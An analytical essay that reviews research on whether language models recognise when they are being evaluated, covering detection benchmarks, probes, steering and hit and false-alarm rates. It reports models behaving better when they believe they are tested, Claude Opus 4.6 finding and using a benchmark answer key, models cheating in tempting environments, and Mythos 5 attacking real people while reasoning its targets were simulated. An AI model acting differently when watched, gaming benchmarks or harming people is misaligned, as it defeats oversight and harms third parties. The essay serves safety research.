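*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a test can mislead. A model schemes, or secretly pursues its own aims, in 5% of test cases, and its developers would accept up to 10% in ordinary use. But other evidence suggests that it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use. If so, its rate in use is 25%, which is above the 10% limit it appeared to meet.

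Even an average over tests and ordinary use can hide a difference in how a model behaves in the two settings. If half of the cases come from each setting, a model that misbehaves in every test and never in ordinary use has a misbehavior rate of 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues need only show that behaviour differs between the two settings, and they don't claim that models are aware in a philosophical sense. They are right that the safety claim fails either way, but the remedy depends on why the behaviour differs. If a model behaves better only because it sees lettered options, developers can remove the options and see how it behaves. If it knows it is being tested, it can probably still tell from other signs, so removing the options will change little.

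### Asking models to spot a test

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) puts the upper limit for people at about 0.92 overall.

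*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

Some of the judgements depended on which model had been the assistant, a cue that had nothing to do with testing. The researchers had six models judge real coding sessions in which one of the six had been the assistant. All six found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Because every session was real, the assistant's identity should have explained none of the variation in the judgements, but it explained about 11%.

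The method also has the problem that asking a model whether something is a test may suggest the idea to it, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Besides, these models were judging a finished transcript, not their own situation, and a model that is good at recognizing tests in transcripts may still fail to notice when it is being tested itself.

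### What 96% means without a false-alarm rate

Current models often raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

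Someone can consider a possibility without believing it. A shopkeeper who wonders whether each banknote is forged will wonder about every forged one, but this doesn't show that he can recognise a forgery. To find out whether he can, we would have to know how often he also doubts genuine notes.

The 96% is a hit rate, *h*: how often the model considers a test when there is one. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is how often it does so when there isn't one. If *b* is the share of all its conversations that are tests, then whenever the model considers a test, the probability that it is in one is

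hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations are tests. With a hit rate of 96%, the model considers the possibility of a test in 96 of those 100. The table shows the results for four possible false-alarm rates in the other 9,900 conversations.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that it is a test when the model considers one | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
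| 90% | 8,910 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 10% | 990 | 9% | 9.6 |
| 1% | 99 | 49% | 96 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% | 960 |

So the false-alarm rate has to be slightly below 1% for the thought of a test to be right even half the time. The last column is the ratio Zalabardo used for Henry and the barns. At a false-alarm rate of 90%, the thought is almost as likely without a test as with one, so it is almost no evidence of a test.

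The share of conversations that are tests matters just as much. Before release, nearly all of a model's conversations are tests, so a model that always assumed it was being tested would nearly always be right, even if it couldn't tell a test from real use. After release, the same assumption would nearly always be wrong.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report hit and false-alarm rates published by Anthropic, whose researchers looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. The researchers found these signs on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In the example above, a 26% hit rate would mean 26 hits and fewer than 99 false alarms, so more than a fifth of the alarms would be right. That is a larger share than a 96% hit rate with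 a 10% false-alarm rate would give.

However, benchmark programming problems look different from ordinary chats even when nobody is running a test. It would be fairer to measure false alarms on real programming work that resembles the benchmark, and the rate could be much higher. When the six models in *EvalDetectBench* judged real coding sessions, they answered "test" about half the time. They were asked directly, and might have raised fewer false alarms otherwise. But a model can evidently rank transcripts well and still say "test" too often, much as Qwen3-0.6B ranked conclusions well while answering YES to all of them.

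### Probes that respond to exam layout

A probe avoids the problem of leading questions, because researchers can read a model's activations without asking it anything. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by subtracting its average activations in ordinary contexts from those in test contexts. The probe they chose had an AUC of 0.816 on a standard set of test and ordinary prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. They concluded that the probe had picked up meaningful features of evaluation rather than just accidental correlations.

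They then tried the probe on four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classed 37% of one collection as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the others. The researchers took this as a warning that safety tests look artificial to models. But the probe also gave test-like readings for some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, which is what we would expect if it responded to how much a prompt looks like an exam.

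Devbunova tested this suspicion on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts that paired each of two formats (exam layout and free-form text) with each of two contexts (test and ordinary use). The figures show how many prompts of each kind the two probes classified as "evaluation".

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Exam | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
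| Opening lines from a set of test dialogues | Free-form | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests to a chatbot | Free-form | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as exam questions | Exam | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and users' requests, so it could not learn to distinguish format from context. It classified the two new kinds of prompt entirely by format. Length can't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language can't explain it either, because the probe labeled almost none of the requests "evaluation" when they were written in an academic style without the exam layout.

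The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so exam layout no longer predicted the label. This probe made the same mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

### Whether the paired probe found the context

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but it may instead have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. Each kind of prompt had its own source, and Devbunova tested the probe on more prompts from the same sources. The probe could have succeeded by telling apart benchmark questions, lines of dialogue, users' requests, and users' requests rephrased by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

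The perfect score on the dialogues makes this explanation more likely. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, without the question that turns it into a test. A reader couldn't tell from "Sorry I'm late, the bus broke down" that it came from a test, but could learn to recognise the collection's style. Devbunova acknowledges that these lines are only a stand-in for conversational tests.

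Both probes were also tested on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. Neither probe classified any of them as "evaluation". A malicious user might send the same requests, so the model may have had no way to recognise them as tests. The result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of tests, but it leaves little reason to think that the paired probe detects one. A better experiment would take each kind of prompt from several sources and test the probe on sources not used to train it.

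Strictly speaking, none of the four conditions was ordinary use, because Devbunova ran all the prompts as part of an experiment, including those that real users had written. The label "ordinary use" described only where the text came from. The same is true whenever researchers feed old chats to a model. A probe based on such labels can detect at most what kind of text the model is reading. To vary whether the model is being tested, researchers have to compare tests with real use, as Anthropic did with its users' conversations.

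### Scores that depend on how researchers word the prompts

Researchers usually build a probe like Nguyen's from a few sentences that announce a test and a few that suggest ordinary use. If the probe detects whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, the exact wording of those sentences shouldn't matter much.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the wording of the prompts matters a great deal. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, and put each of the 36 combinations around the same tasks. Across four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. With one announcement of a test, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

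Two earlier studies had found opposite trends in how the signal changes with model size, and Noël could get either result by choosing different words. A correlation across only four models is normally weak evidence, but each combination gave much the same trend on separate halves of the test prompts, and both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. More test prompts would hardly help, because the ranking of the models changes with the wording. Most studies use one wording, but Noël estimates that a useful comparison needs about nine, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

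In the standard set of test prompts, the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real requests, so a program that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose and score their probe. They checked length and special characters but missed the most obvious cue, vocabulary.

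Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair was labeled as the test. The resulting directions carried no information about testing, but their scores, measured as distance from an AUC of 0.5, were still 70% to 116% of those in one of the two earlier studies.

The other study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025), reported that across 15 models, larger ones scored higher. This result held up better, since correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation between size and score only from 0.600 to 0.561, though Noël could not run the stricter control on those models. Noël criticizes the method of measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

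### Probes on a benchmark they had not seen

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report a more encouraging result for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one beginning "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the probes to separate real chats from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark not used to build the probes. The AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

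The direction came from an explicit statement, yet it also picked out benchmark prompts. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that two different signs of a test put a model in a similar state, as the sight and sound of a rattlesnake might for the kangaroo rat. Benchmark prompts differ from chats in many ways besides their purpose, so success on a new benchmark shows that a probe isn't tied to one source, but not that it tracks whether the model is being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues used a single pair of openings and compared their probes with random directions, an easier standard than Noël's swapped labels. They also reported the best of many layers, and the AUC was below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

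The two Olmo models were available at every stage of training, and probes could already separate tests from chats in the base versions. Base models have had no training as assistants, so their states seem more likely to distinguish kinds of text than to represent the models' own situation. The probes worked better after the first stage of post-training, which could mean that the models began to apply the distinction to themselves, or only that they represented it more clearly.

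The probes' scores had little relation to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK prompts gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The rank correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the awareness expressed in the reply never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Either the probes detect an awareness that the models usually don't mention, or they detect something else.

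### Whether thinking about tests changes behaviour

Interventions have had mixed results. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the models' replies expressed more awareness of a test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction therefore affects what these models write about tests, but this result doesn't show whether it affects anything else they do.

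Other researchers found that steering had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues told a model to do badly on a test, then tried to restore its accuracy. Steering with their probe restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding one sentence to the prompt restored 83%. Steering with separately trained features restored up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons restored about 21%, so the effect had little to do with testing specifically. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports strong probe signals in 35 open models, but steering along such directions had a negligible effect on behaviour in three models.

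Steering may have failed in these cases because researchers chose the wrong direction or layer. It can work when a model does depend on such a state. Devbunova describes an experiment in which Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then suppressed the difference by removing one direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found steering changed safety-related behaviour in models without such training, but the size and even the direction of the change varied from model to model.

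The thoughts about tests that a model writes in its reasoning can also affect its behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, adding such thoughts reduced covert misbehaviour and suppressing them increased it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had a limited effect on their behaviour.

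A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that this made no significant difference to how agents did on safety tests. Telling them what the test was for made a large difference, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect from a wrong one. Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. The agents seem to have misunderstood what the tests were for, and they weren't behaving better for the sake of the test.

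The lack of an effect is hard to interpret, since the agents may have known already or may not have cared. A change in behaviour is more informative. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, Fable 5.2 uses the information that it is being tested when it has it, which suggests that it had not worked this out in many of the original runs, although those were tests too. However, the added sentence also described what the benchmark measured, and this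 may have affected the model more than learning that it was in a test.

Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 support the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the model's internal states during an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected signs of test awareness with a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

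### Which of the five claims the evidence supports

Models certainly detect when a prompt looks like a test (claim 1). Probes can also identify from the models' activations whether a prompt came from a test (claim 2), though a word count of the prompt can often do the same.

The evidence that models use this information (claim 3) differs between models. Fable 5.2 apparently acts on the information when the prompt supplies it, and the audit suggests that Mythos 5.2 acts on its own conclusions. In the smaller open models that most probe studies have used, steering the state along the probe's direction usually does little except make the model talk about tests. Even where steering works, it can't show whether the state represents tests or only their layout.

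An incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026 is better evidence for claim 4 than any of the probes. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was searching the web to answer difficult questions when it noticed that they were unusually specific and had many conditions. It guessed that they came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. The model started from how the questions looked, but its guess named a particular test and could have been wrong, and the answer key was independent evidence that it was right. If a model can have beliefs, this one seems to have known that it was being tested.

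A second incident shows how limited such knowledge can be. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. In the original incident, the model was in a test, but its targets were real people.

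That could be misrepresentation, which claim 4 requires a system to be capable of, or it could be an excuse. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a model's written conclusion that "this is only a test" may not be what it believes, if it believes anything.

So the evidence supports claim 5 for at least one model on one occasion, if models can have beliefs. It doesn't support the general statement that models know when someone is testing them. For Mythos 5.2, the most useful missing number is how often it considers that it might be in a test while helping a real user with similar work.
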